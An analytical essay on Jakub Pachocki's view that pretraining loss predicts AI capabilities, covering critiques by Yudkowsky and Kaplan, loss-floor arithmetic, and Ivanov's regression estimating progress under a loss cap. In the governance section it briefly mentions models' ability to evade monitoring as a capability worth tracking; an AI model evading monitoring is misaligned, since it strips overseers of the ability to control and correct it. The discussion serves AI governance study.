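Pachocki's argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a model gave it, so better predictions let it store the same text in less space. A loss of 0.91 is 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 is 1.10. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from training this compressor, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. In 杨's summary, prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw out what the base model already contains.

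He concludes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Davidmanheim quotes him extrapolating from recent progress to expect "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. According to overfeed.news, he also thinks pretraining research could produce a burst of fundamental advances as early as 2027, which would let models reach that range sooner.

GPT-4o and o3 are difficult cases for this argument. Pachocki can reply that o3's abilities were already latent in a base model with a loss of about 0.90, and that RL only made them usable. That may be true, and RL does work better from base models that already succeed occasionally. But the loss didn't show which abilities were latent or how long it would take to bring them out. GPT-4 reached 0.91 by March 2023, and o3 appeared more than two years later. Epoch rates o3 21 points above GPT-4, compared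 with a gap of 13 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this index, post-training at nearly constant loss raised scores more than the largest early drop in loss did.

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched losses to abilities after seeing what the models could do, so his list shows only that newer models had lower losses and could do more. It can't show that 0.76 was the loss at which models would begin to solve open mathematical problems. RL also advanced over those years, and the list can't separate its effect from that of lower loss.

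Pachocki more or less concedes this about the future when he writes of the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." His forecast is hard to prove wrong, since almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. A testable forecast would specify a task that current models fail, the loss at which models should begin to succeed at it, and how much post-training they receive. Snell and colleagues made forecasts of this kind for much smaller models.

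The size of the next step is also unclear because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. 杨 reports Pachocki's own caution that small reductions could bring large gains as models approach this floor. The size of the remaining gap, and so the meaning of the same drop in loss, depends on where the floor is:

| Assumed floor | Share of remaining loss removed, 0.99 to 0.91 | Share removed, 0.76 to 0.69 |
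|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 44% |

The next step is slightly larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 if the floor is 0.3, and about twice as large if the floor is 0.6. This comparison gives only the relative size of the improvement in prediction and doesn't show what the model would be able to do as a result.

### What a limit on loss would hold back

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Such a limit can control what models can do only to the extent that loss predicts it.

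Loss has some practical advantages for this. Lorica points out that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss, and a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers it to compute for that reason. A developer can also measure loss on a base model before doing any RL, which would give some warning that a more capable model might follow.

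Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. In oaoage's summary, his other two objections are that a company can change the measured loss through its training setup or the evaluation format, and that a limit would push development toward RL, which could be more dangerous. Lorica adds that companies could spend the waiting time looking for better training methods. Instead of relying on loss alone, Kaplan proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

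A model could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. A company manipulating its model's loss to stay within a limit would presumably use a less obvious method.

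Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He fitted a formula that predicts an open model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast as total progress (interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

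The formula has an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for most of the differences between the 19 models, which had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. But the release date stands for everything that improved over those 18 months, including RL, fine-tuning data and the use of longer answers. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit kept developers from lowering their loss any further. Those developers would put more of their effort into RL and longer reasoning, and ability at a fixed loss might then grow faster than in his data.
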